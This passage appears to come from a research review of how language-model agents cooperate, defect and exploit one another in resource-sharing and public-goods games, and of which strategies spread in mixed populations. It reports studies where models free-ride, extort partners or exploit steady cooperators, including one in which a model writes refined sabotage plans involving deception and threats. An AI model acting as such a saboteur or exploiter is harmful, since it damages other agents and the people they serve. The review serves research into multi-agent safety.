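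| Pollution | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs out of 15. The ordinary groups, which had no newcomer, also failed in most pasture and pollution runs. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the four original agents in the newcomer test had instructions to care about their village and the ordinary groups did not.

The fishery results look more like mild exploitation than breakdown. The lake survived every time, and the average catch was about 81 tons per agent, compared with 71 for ordinary GPT-4o groups. The equality score for catches fell from 98 to 86, partly because the newcomer fished for only nine months.

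The grass lasted four or five months in every pasture run, so it was gone within about two months of the newcomer's arrival, leaving time for at most one round of retaliation. In a fishery run that Piatti and colleagues describe in detail, the newcomer took a large catch in month 4, but the others persuaded it to catch less from then on.

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) built more determined saboteurs in the same simulation. Each group of four agents included one saboteur and played for up to 12 rounds. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote several 12-round plans for the saboteur, discarded those that broke the rules, chose the most effective and revised it after every round. The plans covered six kinds of behaviour: greed, deception, threats, punishment, moving first and panic buying. The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted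 on average.

| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the two GPT models achieved the perfect stability that the paper's abstract reports for cooperative agents in general. Mistral 7B exhausted the resource in the first round with or without a saboteur.

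The planning made a large difference. The researchers combined survival, catch, equality and overuse into a health score. For GPT-4.1-mini, a cooperative group scored 100, but a saboteur with a single unrefined plan reduced the score to 51.1, and the full method reduced it to 16.1. A tester who only tells an agent to be selfish may therefore underestimate the damage a competent defector could do.

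It is unclear how much of this damage came from other agents withdrawing cooperation, because one defector can cause a collapse even if the others never change their behaviour. One of the generated plans takes 25 tons every round. Suppose the three cooperators each take 12 every round, just under the sustainable share for a group of four. Together the four remove 61 of the lake's 100 tons in round 1, and the remaining 39 double to 78. They remove 61 again in round 2, leaving 17, which double to 34. In round 3 they empty the lake.

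If the cooperators had retaliated in round 2 by taking 25 tons each, the lake would have run dry one round earlier, so it is hard to tell from survival times whether cooperators retaliated. They could have saved the lake only by accepting worse exploitation, cutting their own catches to 8 tons each while the greedy agent kept taking 25. In a public goods game, a defector only withholds its own contribution and the others can carry on as before, but here the defector uses up the fish the others are trying to save.

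The overuse figures are weak evidence that the other agents changed their behavior. With GPT-4.1-mini, 34.4% of catches exceeded the sustainable limit, and the saboteur made only a quarter of the catches, so some of the other agents must have exceeded it too. But the limit falls as the stock shrinks, so an agent that keeps taking 12 tons is overfishing when the lake holds only 70, even though its catch hasn't changed.

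The punishment plans come closest to a chain reaction, because their saboteur is itself a conditional cooperator. In the published example, it takes at most 8 tons until another agent takes more than that, then takes 40 in every later round. A fair share for a group of four is 12.5 tons, so this agent would treat sustainable fishing as a violation and respond by destroying the lake's fish stock. Punishment was still the most stable of the six behaviours, because the agent did no harm until triggered. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report averages for each behaviour, but not the order in which agents turned on one another.

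### Groups that hold a defector in check

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) give five agents 20 tokens each per round, and each agent decides how many to put into a pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the agents, so each token returns 0.32 to its contributor. In some versions, a manager can punish and reward the agents.

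Four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and one Qwen Plus agent played two games of 20 rounds and contributed something in all but one of their 200 decisions, a cooperation rate of 99.5%. The group had no manager, so nobody could punish a free-rider, but the agents could send public and private messages before every round. The researchers count any contribution above zero as cooperation, even one token, but this low threshold hardly matters here because contributions averaged 19.5 tokens out of 20.

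In groups made up only of Qwen agents, Qwen contributed nothing without communication and contributed in only 62% of decisions when the agents could talk. But among four Claude agents, it gave nearly everything. Unlike the permanent defector in the threshold example, Qwen was persuaded to cooperate by the majority before the Claude agents had a reason to stop contributing. The result therefore doesn't show how long Claude would keep contributing alongside an agent that never did.

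The researchers also ran groups with five different models and no manager, again for two games of 20 rounds each. The other models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3.

| Group without a manager | Decisions to contribute | Average contribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four Claude, one Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| All models except Qwen | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| All except Gemini | 90.0% | 12.5 |
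| All except DeepSeek | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All except Grok | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All except GPT-4o | 84.0% | 16.8 |
| All except Claude | 80.5% | 12.9 |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can hold one defector in check but not two. Qwen and Grok, the two models that defected most on their own, both drifted towards zero cooperation whenever they were in the same group. But the group without Grok had only one of these models, Qwen, and still reached just 85.5%. Four Claude agents may restrain Qwen better than four different models do, and which models are cooperating may matter more than the number of defectors.

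In the group without Grok, 171 of the 200 contributions were above zero. If all 171 were the full 20 tokens, the average would be 17.1, which is the reported figure. So players almost always gave either everything or nothing, rather than cutting back gradually. Qwen had 40 turns and could have made all 29 zero contributions, in which case the other four models never withdrew. The group without GPT-4o shows the same pattern, and Qwen and Grok had enough turns between them to have made all 32 of its zero contributions.

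Grok may have been reacting to Qwen's defection in these groups, which would be one step of a cascade. Grok's contributions fell to around zero in the groups with Qwen but declined only modestly in the group without it. Two games per group are too few to be sure, and the paper plots round-by-round contributions for Qwen and Grok but not for the cooperators. With an elected manager who could punish, all six mixed groups contributed in 99% to 100% of decisions.

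Steady cooperators can also sustain cooperation in a group where it would otherwise decline. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play a public goods game for ten rounds. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V3. Each agent chose what share of its wealth to contribute and got back 0.3 tokens for every token it put in. The researchers replaced none, one or two of the ten agents with bots that always contributed everything, and left the bots out of the averages.

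Without bots, contributions typically began at about 55% of wealth and fell by about 3.1 percentage points a round. With one bot in ten, they fell by about 0.2 points a round, and with two, they rose by about 1.2 points. Showing the agents what each individual had contributed, instead of only the group's average, had about the same effect as adding one bot.

None of these groups had a permanent defector, yet contributions still fell when there were no bots. A decline in average contributions in a group with a defector is therefore poor evidence that the defector caused it. The bots also reversed only an ordinary decline, and a decline started by a determined free-rider might be harder to stop.

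Before each decision, the agents predicted what the others would contribute. Agents in groups with bots contributed less relative to their own predictions than agents in groups without them, so they took some advantage of the bots even though their contributions held up overall. GPT-4.1 was an exception when two bots were present and everyone's contributions were public. The researchers then had each agent play a single round with nine strangers. Those that had played with bots did not give significantly more or less than those that hadn't. Hu and colleagues infer that the agents had adapted to the groups they were in without adopting a norm of cooperation. A developer who relied on steady cooperators would have to keep them in the group.

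Stronger models may influence a group in a similar way. Using GovSim, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that larger, more capable models could bring smaller ones in the same group to a similar level of cooperation. Bad behaviour can also spread through conversation, and *You Only Align Once* (2026) cites studies in which both good and bad behaviour spread between language-model agents. One agent can therefore change a group by persuading its members, even if nobody withdraws in response to a defection.

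### Groups that fail without a cascade

If agents ignore what their co-players do, one defection cannot lead to another, so no cascade forms. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely five recent models fit this description: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the final total is below 120, every player loses all its remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

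Four of the models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, whether or not the target was worth reaching. They responded more to their partners than to the risk, so the paper's title is slightly overstated. The researchers grouped one model with five scripted players that never contributed, which made the target impossible to reach. The table shows the model's contributions before and after the record of play proved this.

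| Model beside five non-contributors | Units given before failure was certain | Units given after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Gemini contributed its usual amount until failure became certain, after about six rounds. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.6 Luna gave less, about as much as a player who contributed its share for four rounds and then stopped. These models withdraw only after everybody else has defected for several rounds, which is a much stronger provocation than one free-rider among six. Qwen contributed more with non-contributors than with copies of itself, the opposite of conditional cooperation.

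One member can still make a group of such slow reactors fail. Six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 of their games, but when Qwen took one of the six seats, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30. Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which was the last, so the others had no chance to respond. A group that had contributed exact shares until then finished with 118 units instead of 120.

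Qwen gained almost nothing from the single missed payment that caused cooperation to break down. When p is 0.9, a Gemini agent that has paid 20 units keeps an expected 2 after a failure, and Qwen, having paid 18, keeps an expected 2.2. Each would have kept 20 if Qwen had paid 2 more units and the group had succeeded. Groups of Claude Haiku or Grok agents coped better with one Qwen member because they usually contributed more than the target required. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92% of the 323 failed mixed games that included Qwen would have succeeded if it had paid 2 units each time it paid nothing in the last round.

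Cooperation in a large network can also decline without collapsing. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put 625 agents running a Llama 4 model on a grid, where each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then settled, averaging 29%. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, cooperation still fell quickly and then levelled off. They did not trace whether defection spread between neighbours. Agents may have turned to defection independently, since defecting on a cooperator earned 10 points and cooperating with one earned 7.

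Agents that withdraw cooperation slowly or not at all protect their group from cascades, but they can be exploited. Grok contributed about 35 of its 40 units when it played with its own copies, far more than the target required. GPT-5.6 Luna, grouped with five Grok agents, contributed only 10.5 units, roughly half an equal share. Gemini and Claude Haiku also contributed less than an equal share when grouped with Grok, because they stopped once the pool was full. Grok's large contributions still put these groups above the target, and its partners kept the units they had not contributed.

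## Which strategies spread in a mixed population of AI systems

A whole population changes more slowly than a single group does in a cascade. The mix of strategies shifts as users switch to agents that score higher and developers retrain theirs to do the same. A strategy can outscore most of its partners and still die out, because its spread depends on its average payoff across all its partners.

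### How common reciprocators need to be

Suppose agents meet in random pairs for 10 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A share x of them play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat earns 9 and the defector 14. Their average scores are

tit-for-tat: 30x + 9(1 − x)

constant defection: 14x + 10(1 − x).

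Tit-for-tat earns more than defection once its share of the population, x, is above 1/17, or about 6%. Below that level, defectors earn more, and agents copy them until no reciprocators remain. Tit-for-tat loses every match with a defector, so its whole advantage comes from matches with other tit-for-tat agents.

A slower reciprocator needs more company. If it cooperates for k rounds before responding to a defector, in matches of n rounds, it does better than constant defection only when

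x > k / (2n − 3k).

| Length of match | Responds after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 rounds | 14% | 50% | never |
| 10 rounds | 6% | 14% | 50% |
| 100 rounds | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

A four-round delay means that reciprocators must make up more than half the population to spread when matches last 10 rounds, but it hardly matters when matches last 100.

We don't have a good figure for how long language models take to recover after an opponent switches strategy. The results table in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* has them recovering after 3.7 rounds, faster than humans, but the paper's introduction describes them as 24.5 rounds slower than humans. The comparison also had only ten human participants.

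Random pairing is the worst case for a rare reciprocator. Agents may instead be able to arrange to meet their own type in a share a of their matches, with the rest random. A few tit-for-tat players can then spread among defectors if 9 + 21a > 10, which requires a to exceed only 1/21. With a delay of four rounds, a has to exceed 1/6. Reciprocators can therefore spread without a large initial share of the population if something helps them find one another.

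Reciprocating agents are at a disadvantage when the final round is known. Among tit-for-tat players earning 30 points each, an agent that defects only in round 10 earns 32, so others will copy it. Once most agents do this, they earn 28 each, and one that starts defecting in round 9 earns 30. Copying can thus eliminate cooperation round by round, starting from the last, even in a population with no constant defectors.

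### From extortion to generosity

An extortioner does well against partners that give in, but in a population it also meets other extortioners. The table shows what a single newcomer earns per round in long games against four kinds of population. The extortioner and the generous player are the strong versions (χ = 3) of the zero-determinant strategies described earlier.

| Newcomer | Among defectors | Among extortioners | Among generous players | Among unconditional cooperators |
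|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant defector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| Extortioner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.73 |
| Generous player | 0.69 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.00 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner earns 2.50 and the generous player earns 1.50. Extortioners earn only 1 with one another, so a generous player that joins a population of them earns more than they do, and its strategy spreads. Generous players earn 3 with one another, so an extortioner that joins them earns less than they do, and its strategy doesn't spread.

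Extortion can still help a population leave mutual defection. Cooperators cannot spread among constant defectors, but extortioners earn as much as the defectors and may become common by chance, after which cooperators can invade. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) describes extortioners in reasonably large populations as catalysts for cooperation but not the stable outcome. The title of Stewart and Plotkin's 2013 paper, *From extortion to generosity*, describes the same direction of change.

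A generous population isn't permanently safe either, because it can drift neutrally towards unconditional cooperation, just as a tit-for-tat population can. With the payoffs in the table, a constant defector can invade once unconditional cooperators make up 28% of the population, and an extortioner can invade once they make up 41%.

The result changes when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers' agents and sellers' agents, because extortioners on the same side never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion does particularly well in this setting, and that the side that evolves more slowly benefits because the other side adapts to it. A company that rarely changed its sales agent could gain from customers whose agents retrained every week. The shapers in mixed training pools had a similar advantage, because they extorted naive learners but cooperated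 with one another.

### Why selfish learning can lose

Selection can also act on how agents learn. McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learners with the fairer kind described earlier, which balances equal payoffs against a high combined payoff. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the partner 2, and both players started with random strategies.

Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs, and most runs ended in mutual defection. When one player used the fairer rule, most pairs ended up cooperating. Starting from mutual defection, the fair learner begins to cooperate occasionally because doing so raises the two players' total payoff. Its own payoff falls at first, but the fair learner can then make its cooperation depend on its partner's, which gives the selfish partner a reason to cooperate too.

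A fair learner in a selfish population therefore earns close to 1 point a round in most of its matches, while the selfish learners around it mostly earn nothing from one another. McAvoy and colleagues found that fair learners routinely invade when learning rules evolve more slowly than strategies. When both evolve at a similar pace, selection favours selfish learning, probably because a fair learner loses out at first and gains only after its partner has learned, so it looks worse when scores are compared early.

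Which AI agents spread may depend on how long they run before someone compares their results. A developer that judged training methods on a year of results could favour fair learning, while users who switched agents after one bad week could eliminate it. Fair learners also sometimes settled for the poorer outcome in the stag hunt, even when paired with each other, because neither could raise their combined payoff alone.

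### How much current models differ

AI systems already form a mixed population, at least in simple games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models from seven developers. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games of coordination and competition.

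New versions sometimes behaved very differently from the ones they replaced. Google's cooperation rate rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. The rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini. The paper's claim that a user who upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would face 33 times as much defection is wrong, because defection roughly doubled, from about 50% to 94%. The upgrade would still replace a partner that cooperates about half the time with one that rarely does.

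The models also played a known last round differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Late defection like Gemini's spreads among reciprocators in matches of known length.

These rates are a poor guide to any fixed tendency in a model. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Cooperation still shifted substantially in the five models they tested, often in opposite directions, and the size of the shift depended on the language of the prompt. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

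The ranking of developers isn't stable across studies either. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar had models write strategies instead of choosing each move, and found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four models. He reports that Payne and Alloui-Cros also found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). A partner can therefore predict little from a developer's name alone.

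### Free-riders that look worse than they are

Whether a free-riding model spreads depends on what people compare. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent started every round with 20 tokens, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6 before the group shared them. Agents could choose to join a version of the game in which members rewarded and punished one another.

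| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

Free-riders here are agents that contributed at most 5 tokens. The o1-mini agents did badly as a group, earning about 40 tokens, the same as if every agent had been a free-rider. Someone comparing whole groups would choose Llama, which earned 7 tokens more per round.

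Suppose one o1-mini agent joins a group of Llama agents and both models contribute their usual amounts. Everyone gets the same share of the pool, so o1-mini earns about 13 tokens more per round than each of its partners. Someone comparing agents by individual earnings would choose o1-mini, but each added copy would lower the group's earnings. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, so the other agents could reverse o1-mini's advantage by spending about five tokens a round between them, but the Llama agents almost never punished anyone.

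The evidence that reasoning causes free-riding is mixed. No o3-mini agents free-rode at medium reasoning effort, but many did at high. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, and some newer models without reasoning also defected in the single-round dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues. Reasoning models may have been the first to behave this way.

### Experiments that copy successful strategies

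*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a game in which agents give resources to others and can consider how generous the recipients have been. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived and passed advice to new agents. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and showed no reliable rise among Gemini 1.5 agents. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, so the study doesn't show which model would replace another in a mixed population.

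*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked models to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the study with newer models. In his populations of 12 agents, those with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each run continued until only one attitude remained. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs when the strategies came from the standard prompt. "Noise" means each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

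| Author of the strategies | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 4 of 12, noise | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without noise, aggressive strategies usually lost even when they started as the majority. But the 1,000-round matches favoured reciprocity, since at that length tit-for-tat outperforms constant defection even when it makes up less than 0.1% of the population. Noise removed most of this advantage, probably by setting off cycles of retaliation.

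Aggression also spread more often when Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies. It took over in 23% of the balanced populations, up from 2%, and in 59% of those with an aggressive majority, up from 12%. An aggressive agent may therefore spread after its developer has tuned it, even where its first version would have failed. Zúñiga Bolívar did not mix strategies from different models, and he drew each model's results from a single set of strategies, so another set might give different numbers.

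Cooperators do worse in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulated 512 users who copied one another's choice of model and whether to instruct it to be selfish or collective. Its public goods game doubled each contribution and split it equally among the group. A contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. The makeup of small groups also varies more by chance, so some contain mostly cooperators and do very well, which gives other users a reason to copy their members.

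Users in this model were only slightly more likely to copy a peer who did better than one who did worse. If their payoffs differed by a tenth of the possible range, a user copied a peer with a higher payoff about 52% of the time and one with a lower payoff about 48% of the time. Selfish strategies could therefore take over in the groups of 64 described earlier without users strongly favoring more successful peers.

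Strategies can spread among AI agents without anyone retraining a model. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different system prompts and had them answer arithmetic problems. New agents, with altered copies of successful agents' prompts, replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents had no memory, feedback or information about how the market paid them.

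In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, which charged for each token of output and paid for any answer, accuracy fell to 10% because prompts that led to short answers also led to wrong ones, even though nothing rewarded inaccuracy. In eight of ten runs of that market, every final prompt descended from a single original. Cooperation could disappear the same way if the prompts that cut costs also made agents worse at keeping track of their partners, although this market was not a social dilemma.

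### Leaving bad partners

An agent that leaves a defector limits its losses and may get a better partner. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) trained 20 selfish learners on the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. After each round, either player could end the partnership and get a random new partner from those available. The agents knew nothing about a new partner's past.

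When agents could choose whether to stay with a partner, mutual cooperation became the most common outcome, whereas agents without that choice learned to defect. Cooperative strategies became dominant only after about 100,000 episodes. The agents learned to start each new partnership with what economists call a hazing period, in which they defected in the first round but stayed with the partner. After that, they mostly left partners that defected.

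Each player loses 2 points to hazing in every new partnership, so a pair that stays together for m rounds averages 3 − 2/m points a round, or 2.8 over ten rounds. But hazing deters agents that defect and then leave. Among agents that trust strangers, such an agent could earn 5 points every round. With hazing, it would have to go through a round of mutual defection before exploiting each new partner, so it would average at most (1 + 5)/2 = 3 points a round. An established pair also earns 3 per round, so one round of hazing only just removes the incentive to defect and leave. A second round would lower the maximum average to 2.33.

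Hazing also makes unconditional cooperators useful. Two tit-for-tat players that both open with defection will keep copying each other's defection, so one has to cooperate before the other does. The trained populations contained both strategies, and the unconditional cooperators that restart cooperation can also be exploited by a visitor.

### Reputation and recognisable agents

A shared record can make many short meetings work like one long match. Without one, a defector that meets ten reciprocators for one round each earns 50 points. If each reciprocator can see the defector's past moves, the defector earns 5 points from the first and 1 from each of the other nine, for a total of 14, the same as in ten rounds with one tit-for-tat player.

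When agents use records of their partners' past behavior, a reciprocator that punishes a defector may be punished by its next partner, because its own record now shows a defection. Partners can avoid this by checking whom the reciprocator defected against, but then they also need the records of its past partners.

Tewolde and colleagues tested both kinds of record with six language models in four social dilemmas, and compared them with three other arrangements in their CoopEval benchmark. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers increased, over 1,000 steps, the share of models with higher payoffs.

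| Arrangement | Equal shares of all six models | After selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single round, no help | 7% | 2% |
| Record of the partner's past | 32% | not calculated |
| Record that includes past partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The fuller record did worse, although in theory it can support full cooperation. The models seem to have used the information badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so an agent gained little from a good record. Shorter histories worked slightly better than long ones. Reputation may work better as models improve, but these results give little reason to rely on it now.

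Reciprocity also depends on agents being able to recognise each other. If an agent can shed a bad record by registering under a new name, its partners must either trust strangers and lose 3 points each time they meet a defector, or penalise strangers at first and lose 2 points with every honest newcomer. Permanent identities avoid these losses, but somebody has to issue and check them, and users give up some anonymity.

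### Mediators and contracts

The two most effective arrangements in CoopEval don't require agents to meet again. One is a mediator, which plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, under a plan that everyone can read. It can cooperate if every agent delegates and defect otherwise, so an agent that delegates can't be exploited by one that doesn't. Everyone has to trust the mediator to follow its plan. Agents also have to recognize that delegating is in their interest, and GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate, reached only 24% on the table's scale.

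A contract makes agents pay one another depending on what they do, so that they no longer gain by defecting. It requires someone to enforce the payments and something of value that agents can transfer. In the experiments, agents proposed contracts and voted on them, and the whole group often needed only one good proposal.

Contracts raised the total payoff but did not always divide it fairly. In a population with equal shares of all six models, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. A score above 100% means a model gained from the payments as well as from cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts, although its score varied widely between games. A mechanism can therefore keep cooperation from breaking down and still allow exploitation.

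The rise in cooperation after selection is encouraging, because the same pressure lowered payoffs when there was no mechanism. Erratic models such as GPT-4o shrank as a share of the population, and the models that remained cooperated more reliably. But this kind of selection only changes the shares of models already in the pool, so it can't produce a new exploiter, and none of the six models had trained to find weaknesses in the others. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, so a population may never leave it if it starts there.

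### What differs outside the laboratory

Freezing an agent's weights stops a shaper from retraining it, but the mix of agents in the population can still change. Users can switch models, operators can copy prompts, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, and a provider can replace one version with another for all its users at once. Suppose 60% of agents are reciprocators that take four rounds to respond in 10-round matches. Selection favors them as long as their share is above 50%, so gradual copying would never bring it below that threshold. But if a third of them are updated to a version that always defects, their share falls to 40% and selection starts to work against the rest.

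Memory and repeated meetings matter just as much. An agent that starts each task without a record of earlier partners treats every partner as a stranger, even one it has met before, so its matches last only a single task. An agent that keeps records, or can consult someone else's, can retaliate across tasks and needs far fewer reciprocators around it. Most of the experiments fix these conditions in advance. Matches in the study of 25 models had a known end, matches in Zúñiga Bolívar's study lasted 1,000 rounds, and CoopEval showed agents only the last three rounds of history in its main tests.

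The studies also leave out different parts of a real population. The 25-model comparison paired models from different developers but didn't let successful ones spread. Zúñiga Bolívar included selection but kept each population to one model, as did Vallinder and Hughes. CoopEval included both different models and selection, but used a small pool and no retraining. Tewolde and colleagues present CoopEval as progress on the research directions for conflict between AI systems in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), and as a guide for institutions that design the rules under which agents meet. They leave tests with purpose-built agents, including fine-tuned ones, to future work.
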